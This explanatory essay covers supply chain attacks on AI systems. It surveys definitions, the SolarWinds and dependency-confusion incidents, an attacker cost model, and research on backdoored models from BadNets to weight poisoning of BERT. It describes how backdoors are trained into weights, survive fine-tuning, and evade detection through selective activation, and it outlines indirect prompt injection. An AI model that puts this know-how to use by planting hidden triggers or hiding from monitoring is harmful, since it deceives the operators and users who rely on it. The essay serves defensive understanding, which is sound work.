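# Supply chain attacks on AI systems

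## What counts as a supply chain attack on an AI system

In a supply chain attack on an AI system, an attacker corrupts something that the system's builders took from outside, such as a dataset, a pretrained model, a software package or a tool that the system uses while it runs. The corruption can then affect every system that uses that component. Criminals and intelligence services first used this method against ordinary software. AI systems contain the same kinds of packages and servers, but they also contain a model whose behaviour comes from training and whose contents nobody can read the way a programmer reads code.

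### The parts of an ordinary assistant

Suppose a retailer wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about orders and refunds. The assistant is built on a language model, which the retailer will rarely have made itself. Another company or a research group carried out pretraining, the first and largest round of training. During pretraining, software feeds the model enormous quantities of text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. A large model has billions of weights, and they determine how it behaves once training stops.

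Developers scrape text from all over the internet because no single source holds enough to train a large language model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to make the most efficient use of computing power. Post-training, which shapes the raw model into a product, relies on example answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. Some of those people work for outside labelling firms. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. Its *Data* entry, which appears on MITRE's D3FEND site, covers attackers who alter labels while a labelling firm is producing them.

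Poisoning means planting data so that a model trained on it learns what the attacker wants. It may simply make the model worse at its job, or it may create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. A backdoored refund assistant would treat ordinary customers correctly and pass the retailer's tests, but approve any claim that contained the trigger.

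The retailer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, in this case old conversations with customers. Any backdoor already in the model may remain. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning by the next user, and other work in which they survived additional safety training. A model can also be derived from several others. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026), a study from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, describes distilled models, which learn to imitate a larger model, and merged models, which combine the weights of several others without new training and inherit from all of them.

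The base model arrives as a set of files from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people publish and download models. Besides the weights, the download usually contains configuration files and a chat template, the small program that arranges a conversation into the text the model reads. MITRE D3FEND's *Model* warns that loading a model often means running code saved in the file, so a model file can do harm before the model produces any output.

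To run the model, the retailer installs software from a package registry, a site such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript) from which an installer fetches packages automatically. Most packages have dependencies, which are other packages they need to run, and those have dependencies of their own. Cesarano and Monperrus counted the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that together make up a complete AI system. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, the installer ends up with 11,508 packages, and the whole stack contains about 392 million lines of code. An assistant may need only some of the 48 projects, but even those contain far more code than a retailer's staff could read.

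An assistant that can look up an order or issue a refund is an agent, a model that acts through tools. Outside developers write many of these tools. According to MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool*, the tools attract attackers because a compromised tool can access the permissions of the agent's other tools. Finally, a release pipeline, the automated system that builds, signs and publishes software, packs the assistant into a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Rented servers with specialised chips then run the image.

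These are all upstream assets, which are things that someone else makes or holds and that an AI system needs while it is being built or while it runs. The assistant is a downstream system because it uses them, directly or through another asset. Inheritance means that an asset's properties, including hidden ones, pass to the systems that use it.

| Upstream asset | Usual supplier | What the downstream system inherits | When the damage takes effect |
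|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and labels | Website owners, dataset publishers, labelling firms | Learned behaviour, including errors and backdoors | After training, when people use the model; for a backdoor, when the trigger appears |
| Base model | AI companies, research groups, anonymous uploaders | Weights and any hidden behaviour in them | While the model runs, often after the buyer has fine-tuned it |
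| Fine-tuned, merged and distilled models | Companies and hobbyists on model hubs | Properties of every parent model | While the model runs |
| Model file and chat template | Whoever uploaded the download | Code in the file; the layout of every conversation | On loading, for code in the file; in each conversation, for the template |
| Software packages | Volunteers and companies, through registries | Code that runs with the installing program's permissions | On installation, on first use or after an update |
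| Agent tools | Outside developers, remote services | Code, instructions to the model, a path to other tools | When the agent connects to the tool or calls it |
| Container images and hosting | Image publishers, cloud companies | A whole software environment, sometimes with a model inside | At the next download or restart |
| Chips, drivers and firmware | Hardware makers | Whatever lies beneath the software | At any time the system runs |

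Organisations tend to inspect a component when they first consider it, so the timing of an attack matters for defence. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes attackers who exploit this habit by publishing a harmless component, waiting until people depend on it, and then releasing a malicious version as an update.

### Definitions

A supply chain attack on an AI system deliberately corrupts an upstream asset, and the systems that use the asset inherit the damage. The supplier may be a victim whose files an intruder altered, or it may be the attacker, having published a corrupted model for others to adopt. Three published definitions differ on which attacks they include.

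MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Compromise* describes how attackers gain "initial access" to a victim's system by corrupting the "unique portions" of its AI supply chain, which may mean hardware, datasets and their labels, some of the AI software, or the model. Its sub-entries are broader than the word "unique", which would literally exclude a general-purpose package that an AI system happens to use. *AI Software* includes the dependency chains of AI frameworks, whatever those dependencies do, and *Container Registry* covers overwriting a stored image, which works equally well against a payroll system. "Initial access" also fits some attacks better than others. A package that steals passwords gives the attacker access to the victim's system, but a poisoned model that misjudges refunds may benefit an attacker who neither enters the retailer's network nor wants to.

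Vassilev and colleagues use a narrower definition. They acknowledge that AI inherits the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain and adds its own dependencies, which include data collection and scoring, third-party models, and plugins. But they cover only attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave the rest to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. Their index lists only model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model itself, under supply chain attacks, though their chapter on supply chains also discusses data poisoning. Practitioners already apply the category more broadly. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, matches its supply chain advice to NIST's codes and puts malicious code in model files under NIST's supply chain heading, although such code does not need to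 exploit the statistical nature of machine learning.

Cesarano and Monperrus define the supply chain but not the attack. They define the chain as the software components that produce, transform, store and serve a system's artifacts, from the first collection of training data to the last run in production. This includes the operating system kernel and the graphics processor drivers. Datasets and weights count as artifacts that the chain handles, not as parts of the chain. Read literally, the definition implies that uploading a backdoored model to an honest, well-run hub leaves every component of the supply chain intact. They plainly do not intend that result, since they discuss backdoored models at length, but it is a reason to define the attack by assets as well as software.

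More usefully, they distinguish between two kinds of artifact. Symbolic artifacts, such as training scripts, prompt templates and container images, specify behaviour through explicit logic, and a person can work out what they do by inspecting them or regenerating them from source. Trained artifacts, meaning weights and everything derived from them, encode behaviour in learned numbers, and inspection alone does not reveal it. Vassilev and colleagues similarly argue that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights for vulnerabilities as they often can with open-source code. The distinction holds in principle, but in practice much of the symbolic material in the stack's 392 million lines also goes unread, and a single download from a model hub can contain both kinds of artifact.

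The distinction also limits what a signature can do. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where, how and from what someone produced an asset. For compiled software, an outsider can sometimes repeat the build and compare the results bit by bit. Two training runs with the same procedure on the same machines produce different weights, so the comparison fails even when everyone is honest. Cesarano and Monperrus identify this as one of four gaps in integrity. Because of it, a retailer who verifies a model's signature learns who signed the file but little about what the model will do.

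### Attacks on the finished system

A direct attack goes through the finished system's own inputs, interfaces or servers. The most studied kind uses adversarial inputs, which are ordinary inputs with small changes that make a model err. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces an example from 2013 in which a model labelled a photograph of a school bus an ostrich after changes too faint for a person to notice. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer tried to prevent. An attacker can also break into the retailer's server, or steal the model's weights by copying the file from it. Without access to the server, a thief can send the model many queries and use the answers to reconstruct it, though Vassilev and colleagues report that this yields a model with similar performance, or pieces of the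 original, rather than an exact copy.

Direct attacks begin once the assistant is in service, whereas an upstream attacker may have finished months before the retailer chose its base model and may never learn the retailer's name. The attacks also require different access. A jailbreak requires only the ability to send questions and see answers, and a break-in requires a password or a flaw in the server. To corrupt an upstream asset, the attacker must be able to publish something that others will adopt or alter something they already use. Some of these attacks require only an account on a model hub, while others require control of a supplier's release pipeline.

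A corrupted package harms whoever installs it, whereas a break-in at one retailer harms that retailer and its customers. This wider reach makes suppliers attractive targets, but it also makes the attacks hard to aim at a particular victim. The difference in reach is smaller for adversarial prompts. Vassilev and colleagues note that some prompts developed on one model work on others, so attackers can use a public base model to prepare attacks on closed systems they cannot examine. But someone still has to deliver the prompt to each target, while the victims of a corrupted package download it themselves.

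A retailer can respond to a break-in by changing the passwords, fixing the vulnerability and restoring a backup, but it cannot recall stolen weights. It can filter inputs to make jailbreaks harder, with limited success. If the corruption lies upstream and someone has noticed it, the retailer can stop using the asset, but only the supplier or the hub can withdraw the original. Withdrawing it does not remove existing copies or models that other people have already derived from it. A retailer that rents its model over the internet has even less control. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that the provider alone decides which version it serves, and a customer cannot return to a retired version.

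Many attacks use both routes. Vassilev and colleagues write that, of the attacks on predictive models in the literature, only backdoor attacks require control of both training data and test data. The attacker plants the behaviour upstream, then presents the trigger to the running system. The second step is trivial in the retailer's case, because anyone can write to a customer service assistant. It may be the hard part when the model sorts documents inside a closed network, and MITRE notes in its definition that the attacker sometimes needs secondary access to complete the attack. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the attacker's behaviour appears. This figure is hard to interpret unless they also state how many tries they allowed.

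If the trigger is a word that ordinary customers use, they will supply it and the attacker does not have to. Smith and Ingram describe an attack in which the hidden behaviour stays dormant in the full-size model and appears when the victim quantizes it, a routine step that compresses the weights to fit cheaper hardware. Other upstream attacks need no trigger. For example, a malicious package can act as soon as somebody installs it.

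A direct attack can also lead to a supply chain attack. An intruder who breaks into a package maintainer's account attacks the maintainer directly and, with the next release, attacks everyone downstream through the supply chain. Whether an act counts as a direct attack or a supply chain attack therefore depends on whose system one is asking about. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* likewise allows for both poisoned data that comes in through the supply chain and poisoned data that an attacker plants after getting into the victim's own systems.

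### Disputed cases

Poisoning a web page in the hope that a developer will scrape it counts as a supply chain attack. Vassilev and colleagues place scraped data in their supply chain chapter, and Cesarano and Monperrus count every web crawl as an external dependency. One could reasonably object that there is no chain here, because nobody vouches for the public web and the attacker has corrupted no vendor. But the developer relies on the page whether or not its author agreed to anything, and the model learns from it. In most cases there are also intermediaries, such as the organisation that ran the crawl or published the dataset, who could have checked the data and did not.

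Hostile text that an agent reads is harder to classify. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and an agent that reads it treats them as commands. Vassilev and colleagues cover this in a separate chapter from supply chain attacks because the attacker only needs to control a resource that the model uses at run time. MITRE D3FEND also lists *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, in which malicious content is left where an agent's tools will retrieve it, as a technique separate from supply chain attacks. But MITRE's supply chain entry on agent tools includes tools that carry prompt injections, and Cesarano and Monperrus treat the collection of documents that an assistant searches as a dependency of every answer.

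In practice, an attack counts as a supply chain attack if it comes through something the operator chose as a standing part of the system. Examples include a tool the retailer connects whose description contains hostile instructions, or a corrupted product database it licenses from a distributor. If a customer sends an email with hidden instructions, the attack is direct because it comes through the assistant's ordinary inputs. The same web page can be part of a supply chain attack when it poisons a model's training data and a direct attack when an agent happens to open it. Some cases remain doubtful, such as an assistant whose search index automatically absorbs pages from many outside sites.

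Honest mistakes are not attacks, although some research on AI supply chain security covers them. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), a study of how developers discuss security problems on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, uses a definition of security issues that includes accidental conditions as well as hostile ones. That suits the study's purpose, because incompatible dependencies were among the most frequent problems in the 753 posts the researchers sorted by hand, and a developer with a broken system may not know at first whether malice or carelessness broke it. Vassilev and colleagues exclude design flaws that cause failures without an adversary. The Australian Signals Directorate includes low-quality data in its supply chain guidance but marks it as "not an intentional attack".

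A bug in a dependency and a base model's susceptibility to jailbreaks both pass downstream just as a backdoor does, and both are supply chain risks. Someone who exploits the bug in a retailer's running assistant is making a direct attack. But if a contributor added the bug on purpose, adding it was a supply chain attack, even though the code is the same as if it were an accident. Outsiders may never be able to prove whether it was deliberate.

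The last case is a package that steals passwords but leaves the model's answers unchanged. MITRE D3FEND's *Malicious Package* covers this case by describing a package that may look useful for AI work and behave as the user expects. Under the NIST scheme, this is ordinary cybercrime on a machine that holds a model. The retailer's model is still at risk, because the passwords may give the attacker access to its files, the training data and the pipeline that publishes the next version, and so a way to change the model later.

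### A narrow definition or a broad one

There is a serious case for limiting the definition to assets specific to AI. This keeps attention on problems that existing practices can't solve, above all hidden behaviour in weights. Companies have had scanners, signatures and inventories for ordinary packages for years, so they may learn nothing new from a term that covers every compromised package on every machine that runs a model. A broader definition would also inflate any count of "AI attacks" with incidents in which AI was installed but played no other part. The Australian Signals Directorate follows this reasoning when it concentrates on what is unique to AI and refers readers to its general guidance for the rest.

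A broad definition includes everything the system depends on. The main argument for it is that attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the AI components. Smith and Ingram, citing earlier work, argue that intrusions into the AI part of a system are often more practical than the mathematical attacks that dominate the academic literature, at least for someone who already has access. Vassilev and colleagues, although their own scope is narrow, cite studies of real vulnerabilities which suggest that defenders should consider data, models, software, networks and storage together. Models and software can also be packaged together, either in a container image or in the model file itself. A definition that covered the weights but not the accompanying code would split one malicious download into two incidents.

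The broad definition fits better, so from here on "supply chain attack" means the deliberate corruption of any upstream asset of an AI system, whether or not the model's behaviour changes. The weakness of this definition is that almost any software is upstream of some AI system, so an attack counts only if the AI system in question actually depends on the corrupted asset. A poisoned package in the retailer's payroll software doesn't count unless the assistant also depends on it.

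## What software attacks before AI showed about trusted suppliers

### A compiler that hid its own corruption

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, used his 1984 Turing Award lecture to explain how he could get into any Unix machine without leaving a trace in the code that people would check. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how he hid the trick in a compiler. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into a binary, the file of instructions that a machine runs. Programmers wrote the C compiler in C, so an existing compiler has to translate each new version.

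Because of this circularity, a compiler can contain information that is no longer in its source code. Thompson's harmless example is the vertical tab, which C programmers write as \v. A programmer first has to write in the compiler's source code that \v stands for character number 11. Once that version has been compiled, the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with \v itself. Every later compiler built this way still translates \v correctly, although the number no longer appears in the source.

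Thompson then made two malicious changes to the compiler. The first made it recognise the source code of the Unix login program and compile it into a program that accepted each user's real password and also one that Thompson knew. This is a backdoor, with the secret password as its trigger. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this change, so the second change made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes whenever it compiled a new version of itself. Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and put the clean source back.

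From then on, a suspicious programmer could read every line of source code for the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong, because the source was clean. Recompiling both from that source would not help, since the only compiler available was the corrupted one.

*Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi's notes on the lecture, reports that Thompson has confirmed he carried out the attack internally. Someone in another department noticed that the compiler's binary grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, because of a small mistake in the hidden code. The source code never revealed the attack. A skilled person can at least take a binary apart and read its instructions, which nobody can yet do with a model's weights.

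Thompson's moral was that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," but almost nobody could use a computer while following that rule. In the lecture's subtitle, Thompson suggests more practically that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software. The SolarWinds attack showed the limits of that advice, because the company's developers were honest and its software was still compromised.

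### SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor their networks. Intruders were in the company's network as early as January 2019, according to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report to Congress by the US Government Accountability Office. The US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, though Russia denied any connection. In October 2019 the intruders added empty code to test whether it would appear in the finished product, and they began the real attack in February 2020.

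The intruders put a program on the server that compiled Orion. They never modified the stored source code, according to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*. *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by CrowdStrike, a security firm that worked on the investigation, explains how the program worked. Once a second, it checked whether the compiling tool was running and working on Orion. If so, it swapped one source file for a malicious version, waited for the tool to finish, and restored the original. A failed build would have brought developers to the server, so the program first confirmed that the file was exactly the version the attackers expected. The attackers also suppressed compiler warnings that their code might cause.

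Customers who checked the update's digital signature found a valid one. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* explains that SolarWinds signed the file after compiling it, when the malicious code was already inside. The signature therefore correctly showed that the file came from SolarWinds but did not protect customers. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the security firm's first disclosure of the attack, traced the infected updates to SolarWinds' own download site, the right place to get them.

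SolarWinds notified about 33,000 Orion customers and said that the attack might have affected fewer than 18,000 of them, according to Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted*. SolarWinds objected to news reports that gave 18,000 as the number of victims, because the figure counts downloads. Some customers never installed the update, so the number of installations is lower and less certain. Others ran it on servers without internet access, where the attackers could not reach it. From records of internet lookups, the company estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021), the adviser, Anne Neuberger, counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. On either count, the attackers exploited well under 1% of the organisations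 that downloaded the update.

### Dependency confusion

The SolarWinds attack took an intelligence service more than a year. In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan described a way to run code inside large companies that required no break-in.

Many companies write packages for their own use and keep them in a private registry. *Dependency Confusion* (Schneier, 2021) recounts how Birsan learned the names of some of these packages and published his own packages under the same names in public registries. An installer that checks both registries must then choose between two packages with the same name. Python's installer could take whichever had the higher version number (Willison, 2021), and Birsan had given his packages high version numbers. Systems at more than 35 companies, including Microsoft, Uber, Tesla, Yelp and Shopify, fetched his code, according to Sonatype's *Dependency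 Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies*. Birsan meant no harm, and companies paid him over $130,000 in rewards for reporting the flaw.

Birsan's targets received his packages automatically, whereas typosquatting, an older trick, relies on a person mistyping the name of a popular package and getting the attacker's instead. He had not compromised any supplier. The companies' installers relied on package names that anyone could register. Sonatype soon counted more than 275 copycat packages, and in 2022 an attacker used the same method against users of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. *Dependency Confusion and Typosquatting* (2024), from SLSA, a project that sets standards for securing software builds, calls both this method and typosquatting "extremely cost-effective".

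### Why trusted assets are an effective route

One altered file on one build server reached thousands of organisations. Neuberger noted that many of the compromised companies were technology firms whose own products could be used for further intrusions. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that the same build-server method could work against many other software makers.

Trusted software is also given permission to run. Orion loaded the infected file as one of its own components, which helped give the attackers full access to the machine. Birsan's packages ran on the machines companies use to build their software. Someone attacking the retailer's refund assistant directly would have to gain access to the order database, but a package inside the assistant may have that access as soon as it is installed.

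Many defences are aimed at input from strangers. A firewall inspects incoming connections, and a chatbot's filter inspects what customers type. An update bypasses both because an administrator fetches it deliberately. Even with an excellent jailbreak filter, the retailer could lose its passwords to a malicious package that runs during installation, before any customer uses the chatbot.

Standard security advice is to install updates promptly because they fix known flaws. *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) describes the Orion file as arriving in what looked like a routine security update, so the customers at risk in the spring of 2020 were those who followed the advice. Stopping updates would be a mistake, since attackers also exploit old flaws, but prompt updating lets whoever controls the supplier decide when new code reaches customers.

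Finally, victims of a corrupted supplier struggle to detect the damage and struggle more to repair it. The infected updates were available from late March 2020, but FireEye, itself a victim, did not discover the campaign until late that year. By then the attackers had already removed their code from SolarWinds' systems, on June 4 according to IT World Canada. Six federal agencies lacked the records to determine what had happened on their networks, according to GAO findings quoted by the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2022). Microsoft left automatic removal switched off in one of its security products because the infected file belonged to legitimate software and deleting it could interrupt service. The US government told users to disconnect Orion, as Stubbs and Satter reported for Reuters. Disconnecting it did not remove intruders who had already collected working passwords, and in January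 2022 GAO warned that the attackers might still have undetected access.

### A simple cost model

All the prices and probabilities in this model are invented. Suppose that attacking one organisation directly costs *c*, so that attacking *n* organisations one by one costs *n* × *c*. Compromising a supplier they all use costs *C*, which the attacker pays once. Only a share *u* of the customers install the bad version before someone withdraws it, so the attack reaches *n* × *u* of them. The fair comparison is with the cost of reaching that same number directly, and the attacker breaks even when

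*C* = *n* × *u* × *c*, which means *n* = *C* / (*u* × *c*).

Suppose *c* is $20,000, *C* is $2 million and *u* is one half. The break-even point is then 200 customers. If the supplier has 10,000 customers, the attacker reaches 5,000 of them for $2 million, or $400 each. Reaching them directly would cost $100 million. One half may be a reasonable value for *u*. According to the Orion figures, a little under 55% of notified customers downloaded the update, although fewer must have installed it.

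In dependency confusion, each fake package has about one possible victim, because an internal package name usually belongs to one company. But *C* in the formula falls to the effort of finding the name and registering it. The method lets an attacker target companies one at a time with very little effort, and it is worthwhile whenever a direct attack would take more.

The model has two weaknesses. The first is that it values every victim equally, although the attacker cannot choose who installs the update. A spy who wants 100 particular organisations gains little from the other 9,900 customers, so *n* should count only the organisations the attacker wants. With the prices above, 100 is below the break-even point and direct attacks are cheaper. If those organisations are well defended and cost $200,000 each to attack directly, the break-even point falls to 20 and attacking the supplier is cheaper.

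| Organisations the attacker wants | Direct cost of each (*c*) | Number the update reaches | Cost of reaching them directly | Cost through the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $20,000 | 5,000 | $100 million | $2 million |
| 100 | $20,000 | 50 | $1 million | $2 million |
| 100 | $200,000 | 50 | $10 million | $2 million |

The last row is closest to the SolarWinds attack. GAO describes the exploited customers as having high intelligence value, and such organisations are presumably hard to attack directly.

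The second weakness is that the wide reach that makes a supplier attractive also makes discovery more likely, which tends to end the attack early. Suppose that at each installation where the malicious code is active, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody notices it, independently of the others. With 5,000 active installations, the chance that nobody notices is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%. Early discovery also lowers *u*, because the supplier withdraws the bad version before many customers have it.

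### Selective activation

An attacker can let malicious code spread widely but activate it in only a few places. The code used in the SolarWinds attack waited about two weeks after installation, then checked that it was not on a test network or a machine belonging to SolarWinds, and that no analysis tools were running. If those checks passed, it looked up an internet address containing a coded form of the victim's domain name, which let the attackers identify the network. They could then instruct the code to continue or to shut down permanently.

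In the model, suppose the attacker activates 50 of the 5,000 installations, and each of the 4,950 left dormant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the attack. The chance that nobody notices rises from 0.7% to about 91%. The attacker still cannot choose who installs the update, but the unwanted installations are much less likely to expose the attack.

Avoiding detection is expensive. The SolarWinds attackers gave up access to nearly all the networks they could have entered. They wrote almost 4,000 lines of code for the first stage alone, and Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) found that they carefully separated this code from their later tools to avoid detection. FireEye found that in many cases they set up dedicated servers for a single intrusion. The simple model leaves out costs like these, which grow with every victim. If each exploited victim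 costs another $50,000, again an invented figure, then 50 victims bring the total to $4.5 million. That is still less than half the $10 million cost of attacking 50 well-defended organisations directly. But ordinary targets cost only $20,000 each to attack directly, so for them the extra work alone costs more than a direct attack.

Choosing only valuable victims also raises the attackers' risk of being caught at each one, because valuable targets often have good security staff. The attackers chose to exploit FireEye, a security company, which then discovered the intrusion.

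A backdoored model is built to misbehave only under certain conditions, so the attacker does not need to write a separate list of checks or run a server that decides whom to exploit.

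## Backdoors in borrowed models, 2017 to 2021

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg of New York University showed how a supplier could hide a backdoor in a neural network, the layered arrangement of weights behind most modern AI. The paper described a "model supply chain" by analogy with those of physical products. Training a good image-recognition network often took weeks on many processors, so users paid a cloud company to do it or downloaded a network that somebody else had trained.

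Gu and colleagues examined both arrangements. A user who outsources training chooses the network's design, hands over the training images and gets weights back. The user holds back some labelled images and accepts the network only if it reaches a target accuracy on them. An attacker who does the training can add images, change labels or set weights by hand, as long as the network keeps the user's design and reaches the target accuracy.

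A user who downloads a trained network usually retrains part of it for a new task, which researchers call transfer learning. The attacker never sees the new data and has no influence over the retraining. Much the same is true when the retailer fine-tunes a base model from a model hub.

### Learning two tasks at once

Gu and colleagues had to fit both the image classifier and the backdoor into the weights of a single ordinary network. The simplest backdoor would be a second network that overrides the classifier when it detects the trigger, but a user who specified the design would notice the extra network.

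The attack poisoned the training data with copies of some images that carried the trigger and the attacker's label. During training, the ordinary images push the weights towards correct answers, and the copies push them towards the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present. One set of weights can produce both kinds of answer with little conflict because the trigger does not appear in ordinary images.

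The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, on which a network without a backdoor was 99.5% accurate. The trigger was a single bright pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark. The researchers tried all 90 ways of making the network mislabel one digit as another. On clean images the error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and in some cases it fell slightly. The network gave at most 0.09% of triggered images a label other than the attacker's. In another version, which made the network label each triggered digit as the next one up, the first layer contained filters (small pattern detectors) that appeared to recognise only the trigger.

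The attack still worked when marked copies made up only 10% of the training set. An outsourced trainer can easily add that many. Someone who can only plant pages on the web controls a far smaller share of the data, and researchers studied that case later.

The next network found road signs in photographs and classified them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note. The network labelled stop signs as speed-limit signs 90.3% of the time when they carried the square, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow sticky note on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

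Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the network without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the backdoored ones. But in the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked each type of sign separately might have questioned that drop.

### The Swedish road signs

To test the second arrangement, Gu and colleagues acted as a user who downloads a backdoored network trained on American signs and adapts it to Swedish ones. They kept the early layers, which detect general visual features, and retrained the last three from scratch on clean Swedish images.

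The Swedish network built from the backdoored American one was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. A Swedish network built from an American one without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger lowered accuracy by 13.3 points in the first network and 2.5 points in the second. This loss was modest, and although the first network misread marked signs more often, the attacker could not choose what it would read them as.

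Some of the backdoor survived because it was in layers that the user did not retrain. In the American network, these layers had groups of neurons, the units that make up a layer, that became active only when the trigger was present. They still responded to the trigger in the Swedish network. But the user had trained the new final layers only on clean images, so those layers had never learned to connect that signal to a particular Swedish sign.

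The researchers then amplified the signal by multiplying the weights leading into those neurons before releasing the American network. The Swedish network's accuracy was 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on triggered ones with a factor of 20, and 59.4% and 30.8% with a factor of 100. The paper's text gives the drop in clean accuracy at factor 20 as 3%, but its own figures show a drop of 4.4 points from the Swedish network without a backdoor. Strengthening the backdoor also lowered accuracy on clean signs, which gave users more reason to reject the network.

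### The Caffe Model Zoo

Gu and colleagues also examined how easily an attacker could distribute a backdoored network through the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of pretrained networks. It was a wiki page that listed 39 models, each with a link to a description and a download address. An attacker could add an entry, redirect an existing one, break into the server that held the file, or alter the file on its way to the user if the connection was unencrypted.

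A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. Caffe's download script compared checksums correctly, but 22 entries listed none. For one model, Network in Network, the listed checksum did not match the file on offer. The entry had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that the model's author had replaced the file and forgotten to update the checksum. The explanation is probably innocent, but a malicious replacement would have looked the same to everyone who downloaded it.

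A checksum also gives no protection against an attacker who writes the entry, because the attacker can list the backdoored file's checksum. Gu and colleagues recommended digital signatures and trusted sources. These would have stopped strangers from swapping files, but not an attack like the one on SolarWinds.

Many projects depended on a few such files. In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found that of 16,167 machine learning projects active on GitHub in 2016, 2,220 (13.7%) used at least one of five popular image networks. Scripts also converted Caffe's models for other frameworks, including TensorFlow and Keras, so a compromised model could have reached people who never used Caffe.

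### Choosing the error in advance

The Swedish experiment left open whether an attacker could make a retrained network produce a particular wrong answer. Ji and colleagues showed that this was possible for single inputs. They made small changes to the weights of a feature extractor, the part of a system that turns an image into a list of numbers for a later part to classify. A chosen photograph of one person then produced numbers resembling those of another, so any classifier the user added tended to identify the photograph as the second person. The attack on face recognition succeeded 97% of the time. The attacker needed a sample picture of the person to impersonate but no knowledge of the user's classifier or fine-tuning.

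*Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced latent backdoors, which only become active when the victim retrains the model. Suppose an attacker wants to pass as a certain employee at a company's door. The attacker takes a network that recognises celebrities and trains it so that any face with a small mark produces nearly the same internal values at a middle layer as the employee's face. The employee's name is not among the network's possible answers, so no test of those answers can expose the backdoor. Later the company retrains the network on photographs of its staff. The final layers learn to link those internal values to the employee's name, so the network gives that name to any marked face too.

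With at most 50 pictures of the target, the attack worked on 96.6% of triggered digits and on 100% of triggered road signs, faces and irises, with one try per image. In one test, the researchers photographed American stop signs with ordinary phones and used the pictures to plant a backdoor in a network trained on German signs. After that network was retrained on American signs, the new network classified every triggered image as a stop sign.

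The attack depends on the user leaving the affected layers unchanged. When the user retrained any layer before the one that held the backdoor, the attack's success rate fell to 0%. An attacker can discourage this by publishing instructions about which layers to keep, as honest suppliers also do. Retraining more layers also requires more data, and in these experiments the model's accuracy fell when the user retrained more layers on the same small set of images.

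### Language models that keep a backdoor through fine-tuning

People who fine-tune language models usually adjust all the weights, so an attacker cannot count on any layer staying fixed. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) described an attack that can work despite this. They tested it on Google's language model BERT, fine-tuned for three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, detecting offensive posts and filtering spam. The triggers were rare character strings, intended to make the model output "positive", "not offensive" or "not spam", depending on the task.

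Their method starts from the way training changes weights. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does at a task, and its gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest. Call the attacker's loss *L*ₚ and the victim's fine-tuning loss *L*ꜰ. If the victim takes one small training step of size *η*, the attacker's loss changes by approximately

−*η* × (∇*L*ₚ · ∇*L*ꜰ),

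where ∇ stands for the gradient and the dot measures how far two gradients point the same way. If they agree, the product is positive and the victim's own training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, each step weakens it. The attacker therefore trains the model, before releasing it, to minimise

*L*ₚ + *λ* × max(0, −∇*L*ₚ · ∇*L*ꜰ).

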